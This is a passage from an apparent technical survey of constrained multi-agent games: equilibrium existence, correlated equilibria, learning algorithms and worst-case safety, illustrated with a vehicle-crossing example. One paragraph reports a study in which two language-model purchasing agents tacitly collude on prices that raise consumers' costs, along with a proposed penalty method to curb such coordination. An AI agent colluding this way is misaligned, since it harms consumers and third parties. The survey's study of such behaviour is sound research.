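The equilibrium policies are stationary, which means that they depend only on the current state.

If the other agents' policies stay fixed, agent $i$ faces a single-agent problem with constraints, which it can solve as a linear programme. A joint policy is an equilibrium if each agent's policy solves its own programme given the other agents' policies. Proofs that an equilibrium exists require that each agent always has a permitted policy, and that its set of permitted policies does not shrink suddenly when the other agents' policies change slightly. *Nash equilibria for total expected reward absorbing Markov games* (2023) derives both properties from a Slater condition.

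The crossing shows why the condition requires the agents to have room to spare. With a limit of 0, vehicle 1 may always go if vehicle 2 never does, but must never go if vehicle 2 goes even once in a million trips. With a limit of 0.1, vehicle 1 may still always go after the same small change, and larger changes only gradually reduce how often it may go. The condition is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. Even with a limit of 0, the crossing has two equilibria, one for each vehicle always going while the other never does.

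The third condition rules out a similar jump in long-run averages. Suppose a robot incurs no cost in one room and a cost of 1 per step in a second room that it can't leave. Its long-run average cost is 0 if it never enters the second room, but 1 if it enters with any positive probability at each step. A discounted cost would rise gradually with that probability.

An equilibrium is harder to guarantee when there are infinitely many states, as in continuous motion. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2022), in *On Approximate and Weak Correlated Equilibria in Constrained Discounted Stochastic Games*, explain that such games may have no stationary Nash equilibrium. They prove that an approximate one exists for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, provided costs and movement respond continuously to actions and every agent always has a permitted policy. In this approximate equilibrium, no agent can gain more than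 $\varepsilon$ by switching to another permitted policy, but each may exceed its limits by up to $\varepsilon$.

*Stationary Markov Nash equilibria for nonzero-sum constrained ARAT Markov games* (2021) proves that exact equilibria exist for a narrower class of games, in which each agent's action contributes separately and additively to rewards, costs and state transitions. Collision costs can't be split this way.

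### Shared limits with an awkward shape

Jordan and Kamgarpour's existence theorem covers games in which players choose once, from a continuous range, under shared constraints. Each player's reward and the constraint functions must be concave in that player's choice. Concave constraints imply that if a player may make either of two choices while the other players' choices stay fixed, it may also make any choice between them.

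The theorem also requires that, wherever a joint choice exactly reaches one or more limits, each player has a direction in which a small change to its own choice would loosen all of those limits. An equilibrium then exists if some joint choice satisfies the limits.

Two older theorems have stronger conditions. Debreu's 1952 theorem requires every player to have a permitted reply to anything the others do, and Rosen's 1965 theorem requires the set of permitted joint choices to be convex. The crossing does not meet Rosen's condition. Either vehicle may always go if the other goes 10 per cent of the time, but the policy halfway between these two is not permitted, because both vehicles then go 55 per cent of the time and the collision probability is 0.30.

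Now return to the two robots that carry a beam past a pillar and must pass on the same side. If one heads straight for the pillar, nothing the other does is safe, so Debreu's condition fails. The permitted joint choices also fall into two separate pieces, one for each side, so Rosen's fails too. In a simple version, the robots choose positions $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, with the pillar at 1/2, and must satisfy

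$$(x_1 - \tfrac12)(x_2 - \tfrac12) \ge 0.01.$$

The new theorem covers this game if the rewards are concave in each robot's own position. It doesn't extend to Markov games in general, where rewards and costs over many steps usually aren't concave in an agent's policy. Jordan and Kamgarpour leave that case open.

A rule against random choices can also remove every equilibrium. *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* (Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-player game with two actions each. From any pair of actions, one of the players can gain by switching. If the players may randomise, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses its first action with probability 5/6 and player 2 chooses each action with probability 1/2. If the constraint allows only a fixed pair of actions, there is no equilibrium.

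### The crossing with a limit of 0.1

Suppose each vehicle cares only about its own earnings and goes with probability $p_1$ or $p_2$. Vehicle 1's expected reward is simply $p_1$, so it goes as often as the limit allows:

$$p_1 = \min\Big(1, \frac{0.1}{p_2}\Big).$$

The same holds for vehicle 2 with the roles reversed. If $p_1 p_2$ is below 0.1, at least one vehicle can go more often without breaking the limit, but at 0.1 neither can. The constrained Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs of probabilities whose product is 0.1.

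| Joint policy | Vehicle 1's reward | Vehicle 2's reward | Total | Both go | Both wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle 1 has priority | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Unequal split | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Equal split | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.47 |
| Vehicle 2 has priority | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shared signal | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| No enforcement | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

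The first four rows are constrained Nash equilibria. They are equally safe but differ greatly in who waits. The equal split has the lowest total of any equilibrium, because two vehicles that hold back independently often wait at the same time. The total is highest when one vehicle never waits and the other waits 90 per cent of the time.

### What a shared signal adds

A traffic light can make the outcome both fair and efficient. Suppose it shows green to both vehicles 10 per cent of the time, green only to vehicle 1 for 45 per cent, and green only to vehicle 2 for 45 per cent. Each vehicle sees its own light and goes on green, so each earns 0.55. The total is 1.1, as high as when one vehicle has priority.

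Boufous and colleagues call this kind of outcome a constrained correlated equilibrium. A device recommends the joint action $\mathbf{a}$ with probability $q(\mathbf{a})$, and each agent sees only its own part $a_i$. An agent could respond by a different rule $\beta_i$, such as "go on red as well". The recommendations are a constrained correlated equilibrium if following them meets the limits and

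$$\sum_{\mathbf{a}} q(\mathbf{a})\,\big[r_i(\mathbf{a}) - r_i(\beta_i(a_i), \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

for every agent $i$ and every rule $\beta_i$ that would keep the joint behaviour within the limits.

At the crossing, a vehicle that went on red as well as green would break the limit, because it would raise the probability of both vehicles crossing at once from 0.1 to 0.55. A vehicle that went on red and waited on green would also break the limit, and would earn 0.45 instead of 0.55. Going on red only occasionally doesn't help either, because the vehicle would have to give up more trips on green than it gained on red to stay within the limit.

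Without the limit, a vehicle facing a red light would gain by going, so the outcome is a constrained correlated equilibrium but not an ordinary one.

Boufous and colleagues also state that a constrained correlated equilibrium exists whenever the set of permitted distributions over joint actions is non-empty, closed and convex. Their proof relies on a function being continuous, but the function can jump when a profitable change becomes forbidden. At the crossing, it jumps if vehicle 1 always waits and vehicle 2's probability of going rises above 0.1, because vehicle 1 is then no longer allowed to switch to always going. The proof therefore doesn't establish the general claim, although the equilibrium at the crossing is easy to check directly.

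Constraints also make equilibria harder to recognise. Without constraints, it is enough to check whether any agent can gain by changing its response to a single signal. Boufous and colleagues give an example in which a player can gain only by changing its responses to two signals together, because the constraint forbids making either change alone. A learning method that tests one response at a time could therefore stop at a joint policy that isn't an equilibrium.

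Jaśkiewicz and Nowak use a weaker equilibrium concept, in which each agent must accept or reject the signal before seeing its recommendation. If vehicle 1 rejects the light, it faces a vehicle that goes 55 per cent of the time, independently of anything vehicle 1 can observe. Vehicle 1 may then go at most $0.1/0.55 \approx 18$ per cent of the time, so it does better to accept. Jaśkiewicz and Nowak prove that such equilibria exist even with infinitely many states, under a strong Slater condition and the same continuity assumptions as before.

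### Why would a selfish agent keep to the limit?

The definition of a constrained equilibrium assumes that agents make only permitted changes. If nothing enforces the limit at the crossing, both vehicles always go and collide, because going always earns more than waiting. Boufous and colleagues note that the usual answers are an agreement, self-restraint or outside enforcement such as regulation, but they do not discuss the question further.

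Agents have their own reason to be careful if a crash lowers their reward. In Boufous and colleagues' version of the crossing, each vehicle loses 1 when both go, instead of gaining 1. A vehicle then benefits from going only if the other goes less than half the time. In two equilibria, one vehicle always goes and the other always waits. In a third, each goes half the time, and they crash in a quarter of trips.

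The crash rate depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a crash reduces each vehicle's earnings by $F > 1$. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each goes with probability $1/F$, so they crash with probability $1/F^2$. Keeping this probability to 0.1 or less requires a penalty of at least $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ times what a vehicle earns by going. If $F$ is below 1, both still go every time.

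An average limit is also hard to police. With a limit of 0.1, a single trip in which both vehicles go doesn't prove that either has broken a rule. A regulator would need to observe many trips to distinguish a 10 per cent collision rate from a 15 per cent one, and would still have to decide which vehicle had gone too often.

### Who has to wait?

Even with perfect enforcement, the equilibrium condition doesn't determine how the vehicles share the waiting. If vehicle 1 has priority, vehicle 2 can't improve its position alone, because it is allowed to go more often only after vehicle 1 starts going less often, which vehicle 1 has no reason to do. The equilibrium they reach may depend on which vehicle started going more often first, so the Jaśkiewicz and Nowak conditions, like the other existence results, don't determine whether the outcome is fair.

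Disagreement about which equilibrium to play can be dangerous. If each vehicle assumes that it has priority, both always go, although each is playing its part in a different safe equilibrium. A signal solves this problem only if the vehicles agree on its meaning. In one of Boufous and colleagues' examples, a light always shows green to one vehicle and red to the other, and the constraint requires exactly one of them to go. "Go on green" is an equilibrium if both vehicles follow it, and so is "go on red". If one vehicle goes on green and the other goes on red, they crash in half of all trips and both wait in the other half.

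A constraint can also keep agents at a poor outcome. In another example by Boufous and colleagues, two players choose to be peaceful or aggressive, and a signal could help them earn 7 each. Under a certain constraint, they can instead settle at 4.33 each, with both aggressive a third of the time. Either player would earn 4.67 by always being peaceful, but the constraint forbids that change.

### Who else is affected?

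The definition of an equilibrium also leaves out people outside the game. Suppose pedestrians can use the crossing only when both vehicles wait. Under the equal split, both vehicles wait in 47 per cent of trips. The traffic light raises each vehicle's reward from 0.32 to 0.55, but it never makes both vehicles wait, so pedestrians can never cross.

*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) gives the example of two language-model purchasing agents that work for different organisations. Without being told to collude, they settle into a pattern of splitting prices that benefits both organisations and raises costs for consumers. A cartel can be stable in the same way, because no member gains by leaving it.

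Their method, SEPO, trains an agent to maximise

$$u(\pi) - \lambda_e\, e(\pi) - \lambda_c\, c(\pi) - \lambda_x\, x(\pi),$$

where $u$ is the agent's payoff. The first penalty, $e$, measures how much hostile opponents gain at the agent's expense, $c$ measures how readily it joins in harmful coordination with a willing partner, and $x$ measures harm beyond the two players' own interests. In an auction, for example, $x$ measures how far the items fail to go to the bidders who value them most. Arumugam and colleagues tested SEPO on two small language models in five kinds of two-player game.

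The separate penalties show what an equilibrium leaves out, but the experiments provide little evidence that the last two work. The external harm score of one model, Qwen, fell from 0.49 to 0.26 in the auction but rose from 0.15 to 0.26 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. None of the six reported measures tracks collusion separately.

The training procedure, as described, also cancels these two penalties. It compares runs against the same opponent and reinforces the actions from runs that scored above average. If two runs earn 3 and 1 and both receive a penalty of 0.5, their scores become 2.5 and 0.5, but each is still 1 away from the average, so the penalty doesn't affect what the model learns. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and calculate the exploitability penalty separately for each run, but they describe the other two penalties as the same for all runs against an opponent.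 Comparing the runs one round at a time, as they do, doesn't help, because each of these penalties is still the same for every run in a given round.

If designers know who could be harmed, they can add a limit for those people instead. At the crossing, they could require both vehicles to wait together in at least 20 per cent of trips. The light would then show red to both in 20 per cent of trips, green to both in 10 per cent, and green to only one vehicle in 35 per cent each. Each vehicle would earn 0.45 instead of 0.55, and the pedestrians could cross in one trip out of five.

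## How can agents with different goals learn a safe equilibrium?

A safe equilibrium can exist even if the agents have no practical way to find it. Jordan and Kamgarpour point out that finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard for one-shot games without constraints. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every such game in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Researchers therefore restrict the class of games or accept a weaker kind of equilibrium. Much of the work on games with constraints concerns potential games, where an agent that raises its own reward also raises a shared function called the potential, so a series of such improvements can't lead back to where it started.

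### Taking turns

The coordinate ascent method of Alatur and colleagues needs a joint policy that already meets the limits. It then repeats three steps:

1. Each agent works out its best permitted policy while the others keep theirs. With the others fixed, this is a single-agent problem, so it has no duality gap and standard methods can solve it.
2. The agents compare how much each would gain.
3. The agent with the largest gain changes its policy, and the others keep theirs. If no gain exceeds $\varepsilon/2$, everyone stops.

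Each change raises the potential by more than $\varepsilon/2$. With $n$ agents, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the potential can rise by at most $nH$, so the agents stop within $2nH/\varepsilon$ rounds. Each agent's solver may miss a gain of up to $\varepsilon/2$, so when they stop, no agent can gain more than $\varepsilon$ from a permitted change.

In the crossing example, only one agent may change at a time because two changes that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose each vehicle cares about its own earnings, the limit on the collision probability is 0.1, and each starts by going 20 per cent of the time. The collision probability is then 0.04. Either vehicle could safely start going 50 per cent of the time, since $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, but if both did so at once, they would collide in 25 per cent of trips. Under coordinate ascent, vehicle 1 makes the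 change first, and vehicle 2 then cannot earn more without exceeding the limit. They stop at earnings of 0.5 and 0.2, which is one of the equilibria in the previous section.

The two vehicles had equal gains, so an arbitrary tie-break decided which had to wait more. The result also depends on the starting policy. If both vehicles start by always waiting, the first to change its policy goes every time and the second goes 10 per cent of the time, for a total of 1.1 instead of 0.7.

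Alatur and colleagues warn that every intermediate policy has to meet the limit exactly. Suppose vehicle 1's solver is slightly off and returns 51 per cent, which makes the collision probability 0.102. To get back within the limit, one of the vehicles would have to go less often. That would lower its reward, and the algorithm accepts only changes that raise it. The vehicles therefore stop at an unsafe policy.

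Finding a safe starting policy is easy in principle if there is only one limit. The agents can ignore their rewards and minimise the cost together. This is a cooperative problem without limits, so it has a deterministic solution that the agents can carry out separately. With several limits, finding a safe starting policy can be hard.

In one test, two agents with a shared reward crossed a 4×4 grid to the same target, with a limit of 0.1 on their expected number of collisions. On average over 20 runs, they started with no collisions and finished close to the limit. The agents already knew how the environment worked, so the test checked the turn-taking but not the learning. In a second test, a congestion game in which the agents had different rewards, the cost also started below the limit and ended close to it.

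### What safe exploration requires

Agents that don't know the environment have to estimate their best policies and their gains from samples. If they have a simulator that returns a next state for any state and joint action, Alatur and colleagues show that the number of samples they need grows as

$$\frac{n\,|S|\,H^8 \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^3\,\zeta^2},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a term that grows more slowly with $H$. Here $\zeta$ is the room under the limit that every agent can create alone, whatever the others do. An agent that works from samples needs this room because its estimates are slightly wrong and its policy must still meet the limit. At the crossing, a vehicle creates the most room by waiting, so $\zeta$ equals the limit. Tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies this bound by 100.

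Without a simulator, the agents learn by running their policies, and the bound becomes

$$\frac{n\,|S|^2 H^{10} \sum_i |A_i|}{\varepsilon^5\, c^2}.$$

The limit now has to hold during learning as well, so at the start of its turn each agent needs a policy that leaves a margin of at least $c$ before the limit, given the others' current policies. The agent explores from that policy. At the crossing, once vehicle 1 has used up the limit, vehicle 2 can't explore from its current policy and must first go back to waiting. With high probability, every joint policy the agents run then meets the limit on average.

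This assumption excludes tasks in which safety takes active cooperation, such as carrying a beam past a pillar.

Both bounds contain the sum of the agents' action counts rather than their product, so they don't grow exponentially with the number of agents. But the factor $H^8$ is 100 million for episodes of ten steps, so the bounds are more useful for comparing methods than for planning an experiment. They also cover only one limit, because the single-agent solvers they rely on handle only one.

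### Games that are almost potential games

Few real games have an exact potential, so *Markov α-Potential Games* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows an approximate one. A function $\Phi$ is an $\alpha$-potential if, whenever one agent changes its policy, the change in $\Phi$ differs from the change in that agent's value by at most $\alpha$. The paper shows that every Markov game with finitely many states and actions has such a function for some $\alpha$, and gives an optimisation method that finds an upper bound on $\alpha$. One class it studies is perturbed team games, in which the agents' rewards differ slightly from a common reward.

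Das and Eksin, in *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, add limits and use nearly the same turn-taking algorithm. An agent's estimated gain must exceed $\varepsilon/2$ before it may change. Estimation errors can account for $\varepsilon/4$ of that, and the imperfect potential for another $\alpha$, so each change raises the potential by at least $\varepsilon/4 - \alpha$. The algorithm is therefore certain to make progress only if $\varepsilon > 4\alpha$. With rewards between $-1$ and 1, it stops within

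$$\frac{4n\,\big(\alpha + \tfrac{2}{1-\gamma}\big)}{\varepsilon - 4\alpha}$$

rounds with high probability. For two agents with $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 3$, that is 164 rounds. In this game an agent's value can range from $-10$ to 10, so a remaining gain of 3 is noticeable but not large.

The guarantee is uninformative for strongly opposed agents, even though every finite game has an $\alpha$-potential. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins 1 from the other if the coins match, and loses 1 if they don't. From any pair of choices, the loser can gain 2 by switching, and four such switches lead back to the start. The players' gains add up to 8 around this loop, while the changes in $\Phi$ must add up to zero, so $\alpha$ is at least 2. The guarantee then begins at $\varepsilon = 8$, although no player can gain more than 2 by switching.

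Das and Eksin assume a solver that always returns a permitted policy, so every joint policy the agents adopt stays within the limits. The solver draws its samples from a simulator, so the result doesn't cover safe exploration in the real world.

### Solving the same game at different prices

Agents can also replace their limits with penalties in their rewards and solve the resulting game without limits. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* applies this idea to games with any mix of goals. Each agent has its own limits and its own multipliers, which set the size of its penalties. The agents solve the penalised game, simulate it to estimate their rewards and violations, adjust their multipliers, and repeat. The sequence of solutions converges to a Nash equilibrium that meets the limits but is nonstationary, so the agents' policies change over time.

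At the crossing, suppose each vehicle receives a penalty $\lambda$ whenever both go. If $\lambda$ is below 1, both always go. If it is above 1, one equilibrium is for vehicle 1 to go and vehicle 2 to wait. With a collision probability limit of 0.1 and step size $\beta$, the penalty falls by $0.1\beta$ in a round where vehicle 2 waits and rises by $0.9\beta$ in a round where both go. Over time, vehicle 2 therefore waits in nine rounds out of ten. The collision probability averages 0.1, and neither vehicle can gain without pushing that average above the limit, but a collision is certain in every tenth round.

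The limit therefore holds on average over rounds, and the vehicles have to keep following the schedule after training. If they froze their policies in a bad round, they would always collide. Feng and colleagues also penalise violations of a shared limit, and their method outputs a weighted choice among the rounds. It has the same weakness if the agents choose once and keep the result.

The outcome also depends on which equilibrium the agents find at each value of $\lambda$. For $\lambda > 1$, the game also has the randomised equilibrium that a crash penalty produces. If the agents always choose it, $\lambda$ settles at about 3.2 and the vehicles end up at the equal split, which is stationary and fair but has a total reward of only 0.63. Enforcing the limit through $\lambda$ also leaves the agents with a general Nash problem to solve in every round, the hard problem they started with.

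These difficulties disappear when each choice of multipliers leads to exactly one equilibrium. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) studies robots with linear motion, quadratic costs and normally distributed noise, and limits the probability of violating a constraint. Under suitable conditions, the game with fixed multipliers has a unique equilibrium in which each robot's action is a linear function of the state. The method replaces the probability limits with stricter linear ones and adjusts the multipliers step by step. Its error shrinks in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ rounds, and the computed policies satisfy the original limits as $k$ grows. However, the robots calculate these policies from a known model rather than learning them by trial and error.

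### Learning to follow a shared signal

Correlated equilibria are easier to compute than Nash equilibria. In *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game*, Chen, Ma and Zhou (2022) propose them as a substitute that agents can find in polynomial time, and use a primal-dual method to learn them.

A penalty can turn a constrained correlated equilibrium into an ordinary one. The earlier traffic light shows green to both vehicles in 10 per cent of trips and to only one in the rest. Suppose each vehicle loses 2 when both go. On red, the other vehicle always goes, so going would earn $1 - 2 = -1$. On green, the other vehicle goes with probability $0.1/0.55 \approx 0.18$, so going earns about 0.64 on average. Each vehicle therefore does best by following the light, even if no rule forbids any action.

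The learning method still has to find the right penalty. With a penalty of 2, each vehicle could also settle on going half the time, independently of the other, so that they collide in 25 per cent of trips and the penalty has to rise. As with other primal-dual methods, early rounds can therefore break the limit, and the guarantee applies to a mixture of rounds. The agents can reproduce that mixture by using a shared random number to choose which round's policies to follow, which a correlated equilibrium allows.

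When Chen, Ma and Zhou use V-learning to solve the penalised games, the data required grows as $H^9 |S|\,|A|^2/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining duality gap. V-learning estimates the value of each state instead of each joint action, which avoids a table that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The earlier *Learning Stationary Correlated Equilibria in Constrained General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) also gives each agent its own multiplier and learns correlated equilibria of the penalised game. It proves convergence only in the limit of endless learning, and only to a small neighbourhood of the equilibria.

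### Opponents with one budget

Ding and colleagues give bounds for their game between two opponents with a shared budget. While playing, each player sees only its own state, which the other can't affect. The reward depends on both players and may change arbitrarily between episodes. The constraint limits the sum of one cost per player, such as the water that two rival farms draw from one reservoir, so it can't cover collisions, which depend on both players' positions together.

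These assumptions remove the cause of the duality gap in teams. Each player's occupation measures form a convex set, and the budget is linear in them, so the average of two permitted pairs is also permitted. The players don't know how their own states change, so each keeps a set of models consistent with its data and explores optimistically within it. A multiplier rises when the players together exceed the budget. Ding and colleagues also assume that some joint policy stays strictly within the budget.

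They prove that regret and violation over $T$ episodes both grow no faster than

$$(|X| + |Y|)\,L\,\sqrt{T(|A| + |B|)},$$

where $X$ and $Y$ are the players' state sets, $A$ and $B$ their action sets, and $L$ the length of an episode. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many episodes.

Violation means the total excess over all episodes, or zero if that total is negative, so episodes below the budget cancel episodes above it. Players who exceed the budget by 2 in every odd episode and stay 2 below it in every even one have a violation of zero. As $T$ grows, the players meet the budget on average over training, but they may exceed it in any particular episode.

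The regret bound is a weak guarantee because it measures how each player's policies would have done against the opponent's equilibrium policy, not against the opponent's best reply. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal probability. Every policy earns zero on average against such an opponent, so even a player who always shows heads has zero regret, although an opponent could learn to beat that player every time. Ding and colleagues call their measure weak regret and explain that the usual stronger measure is hard to bound, both statistically and computationally.

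### Learning at the same time

If agents take turns updating their policies, they need a schedule and a way to compare their gains, which competitors may not want to share. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Jordan, Barakat and He, 2024) instead lets all agents update at once. Each agent observes the shared state, its own action and reward, and a common cost, but not the other agents' actions or policies.

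The algorithm works in rounds. In round $t$, the agents try to find

$$\pi^{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Big\{\Phi(\pi) - \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi^t\|^2 \;:\; J_c(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2\eta}\|\pi - \pi^t\|^2 + \beta \le d\Big\}.$$

The objective penalises the squared distance from the current policy, which discourages large changes. The constraint also counts this distance as extra cost, so a large change is allowed only if its own cost is well below the limit. If $\eta$ is small enough, the added terms also make the round's problem convex, although the original problem isn't. The constant $\beta$ leaves a small margin below the limit.

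The agents can work on this joint problem separately. A small change in an agent's policy changes the potential by exactly as much as it changes that agent's reward, so no agent needs to know the potential. The squared distance is also a sum of one term per agent. Within a round, each agent takes many small steps and checks the common cost before each one. It moves towards a higher reward if the estimated cost is low enough, and towards a lower cost otherwise. All the agents observe the same cost, so they switch together.

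Suppose again that both vehicles start by going 20 per cent of the time, and ignore the distance terms and the reserve. If each step towards reward raises both shares by 2 percentage points, they reach 32 per cent after six steps. The collision probability is then 0.102, which shows that joint policies can briefly exceed the limit during learning. The vehicles next take a step to reduce cost, which lowers both shares to about 31.4 per cent and the probability to 0.098. They end up close to the equal split, whereas taking turns to learn from the same start gave earnings of 0.5 and 0.2. Simultaneous learning is fairer here, but total earnings are lower.

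Jordan and colleagues prove that some round of the algorithm produces an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. With exact gradients, the number of steps needed grows as $\varepsilon^{-4}$. With sampled data, the number of samples grows as $\varepsilon^{-7}$, and the guarantee holds only in expectation, so a single run may do worse. The theorem doesn't identify which round succeeds, and the algorithm returns the policy from the last one, which the guarantee may not cover. In the exact version, a round in which the joint policy barely changes is a sign that the agents have reached an approximate equilibrium, but each agent can see only the change in its own policy.

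The proof has several conditions:

- The starting policy must meet the limit with room to spare.
- From every policy strictly within the limit, the agents must be able to reach a fixed amount of room without moving far. This rules out pockets of the safe set where all nearby policies are also close to the limit.
- Episodes must have some chance of starting in any state that the agents can reach.
- All agents must run the algorithm with the same settings. At the end of each round, they must also randomly pick the same step's policy, for which they need a common random number.

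Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a shared algorithm is a form of implicit coordination. The common cost is also a strong assumption, since the three delivery robots that each measured only their own costs couldn't tell when to switch. If agents have different limits on the same cost and can tell each other those limits, they can all use the strictest one. Handling agents with different cost functions remains an open problem.

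The table compares how the amount of data needed grows as the target equilibrium becomes more exact. For the correlated method, unlike the others, $\varepsilon$ is a duality gap.

| Method | What the agents must coordinate | Data grows as | Data needed to halve $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alatur and colleagues, with a simulator | turns and a comparison of gains | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 8 times as much |
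| Chen, Ma and Zhou | a shared random signal | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 16 times |
| Alatur and colleagues, with safe exploration | turns and a comparison of gains | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | 32 times |
| Jordan and colleagues | settings and a common random number | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 128 times |

The experiments by Jordan and colleagues test convergence more than safety. In one experiment, groups of two, four or eight factories choose between clean production, with a profit of 2, and dirty production, with a profit of 4. If any factory chooses dirty production, all of them pay a tax of 4 in the polluted state that follows. The constraint sets a minimum for total output, so it limits how often the factories may be clean. In the other experiment, small electricity producers decide how much to sell, and the constraint caps their total sales. In both experiments, the agents converged and met the limits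 approximately or on average.

Independent learning is simpler when no agent's actions can violate another's constraint. *Computing Nash Equilibria in Potential Games with Private Uncoupled Constraints* (2024) covers one-shot potential games in which each player's convex constraint depends only on its own strategy. Players who follow the gradient of a specially constructed Lagrangian reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium in a number of steps that grows as $\varepsilon^{-6}$. Jordan and Kamgarpour study one-shot potential games with shared constraints and propose methods in which each player uses only its own gradient. Their setting is deterministic, so the gradients have no sampling noise.

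### One continuous run

All the learning methods above hold policies fixed while the agents collect data or solve a problem, but agents that operate continuously may not be able to pause or restart. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) studies players who each see only their own realised cost and update after every step, in their current state. The average amount that a player could still gain shrinks as $T^{-2/15}$ over $T$ steps, down to a floor that depends partly on $\alpha$, so halving the part that shrinks takes about 180 times as many steps. If the players may hold their policies fixed while they collect samples, the rate improves to $T^{-1/4}$, and halving takes 16 times as many steps.

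A faster rate is possible even without a potential if no player affects another's state. For such games, Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, proves a rate of $T^{-1/2}$ for convergence to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by ignoring the common pattern of play and following one fixed policy instead. Convergence to an approximate Nash equilibrium needs a further stability condition on the game.

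Neither of these results includes cost limits.

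## What can one agent guarantee against an opponent?

An equilibrium protects an agent only while the other agents follow their equilibrium strategies. Against a stranger or a rival, an agent may need a guarantee that holds whatever the opponent does. Researchers use "safe" for two such guarantees, a minimum average payoff and the avoidance of physical harm.

An agent can guarantee itself a minimum reward without guaranteeing safety, or safety without a good reward. Suppose a vehicle earns 3 for going at a crossing and loses 1 if it crashes. If it always goes, it earns at least 2 per trip, although it may crash every time. A robot footballer that keeps away from every opponent may avoid all contact and still lose every match.

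### Securing a payoff

In a zero-sum game, the value $v$ is the most that agent 1 can secure on average against any opponent:

$$v = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} J_1(\pi_1, \pi_2).$$

McCracken and Bowling (2004) call a strategy safe if it guarantees at least $v$, and $\varepsilon$-safe if it guarantees at least $v - \varepsilon$. They wanted agents to exploit an opponent's habits without becoming easy to exploit themselves.

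In rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, an agent that plays all three moves with equal probability secures the value, which is 0. Suppose the opponent seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper would earn 0.25 per round on average, but would lose every round if the opponent switched to always playing scissors. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the best reply is to play rock 33.3 per cent of the time, paper 43.3 per cent and scissors 23.3 per cent. On average, this earns 0.05 per round if the agent is right about the opponent and loses at most 0.1 per round if it is wrong. McCracken and Bowling adjust $\varepsilon$ during play according to the agent's gains and losses, so that its average payoff doesn't fall below $v$ in the long run.

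Outside zero-sum games, preparing for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because an opponent may have to hurt itself to hurt the agent. Ganzfried's safe equilibrium (2022) is a compromise. Each agent assumes that its opponent plays the equilibrium with probability $p$ and otherwise does whatever is worst for the agent. It therefore maximises

$$p\,J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}^*) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_{-i}} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

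At $p = 1$ a safe equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and at $p = 0$ each agent maximises its worst-case payoff. Ganzfried proved that a safe equilibrium exists in every finite one-shot game, but finding one is PPAD-hard, as is finding a Nash equilibrium.

Suppose vehicle 1 has priority at the crossing, and its payoff is 1 for crossing safely and −9 for crashing. If it goes, its weighted payoff is $p - 9(1-p)$, so it should go only if $p$ is above 0.9. At $p = 0.95$ it goes, and if the other vehicle ignores the priority in 5 per cent of trips, they crash in those trips. A safe equilibrium can therefore include crashes, because the payoff for a crash is weighed against other payoffs.

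### The worst-case safety value

Ruling out harm at every step takes a different objective. The shared budget of the two opponents in Ding and colleagues' game won't do, because single episodes may exceed it. Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac (2022), in *ISAACS*, use a safety margin $g(x)$, which is negative in every state the agent must avoid, and define the worst-case safety value as

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2}\min_{t \ge 0}\, g(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

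The agent maximises the smallest margin it will ever have, and the opponent minimises it. $V(x)$ is at least zero exactly when the agent has a single policy that, starting from $x$, keeps it safe against every opponent policy. In the cooperative safety value, all the agents maximise. Hsu and colleagues use the opponent to represent modelling errors and outside forces, but the definition also covers a rival robot.

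The value satisfies a recursion,

$$V(x) = \max_{a_1}\min_{a_2}\min\{g(x),\, V(x')\},$$

where $x'$ is the state that follows $x$ under actions $a_1$ and $a_2$. The order of the maximum and the minimum matters. Suppose two people meet in a corridor, each steps left or right, and they collide if they end up on the same side. If the agent has to choose first, a hostile opponent can always step in front of it. If the agent chooses second, it can always get past. The recursion makes the agent choose first, so a state counts as safe only if the agent has an action that works against every reply.

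A pursuit example shows how much room this can require. An agent is three steps from a refuge, a pursuer gains one cell on it at each step, and the gap must never fall below one cell. The margin is the gap minus 1. If the gap starts at 4, it shrinks to 1 by the time the agent reaches the refuge, so the smallest margin is 0 and the agent is just safe. If it starts at 3, it shrinks to 0, and the agent cannot prevent this. A cooperative partner could keep its distance, so starting gaps of 1, 2 and 3 would also be safe if the other agent were a partner.

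At the crossing, only waiting is safe.

### Training against a learned adversary

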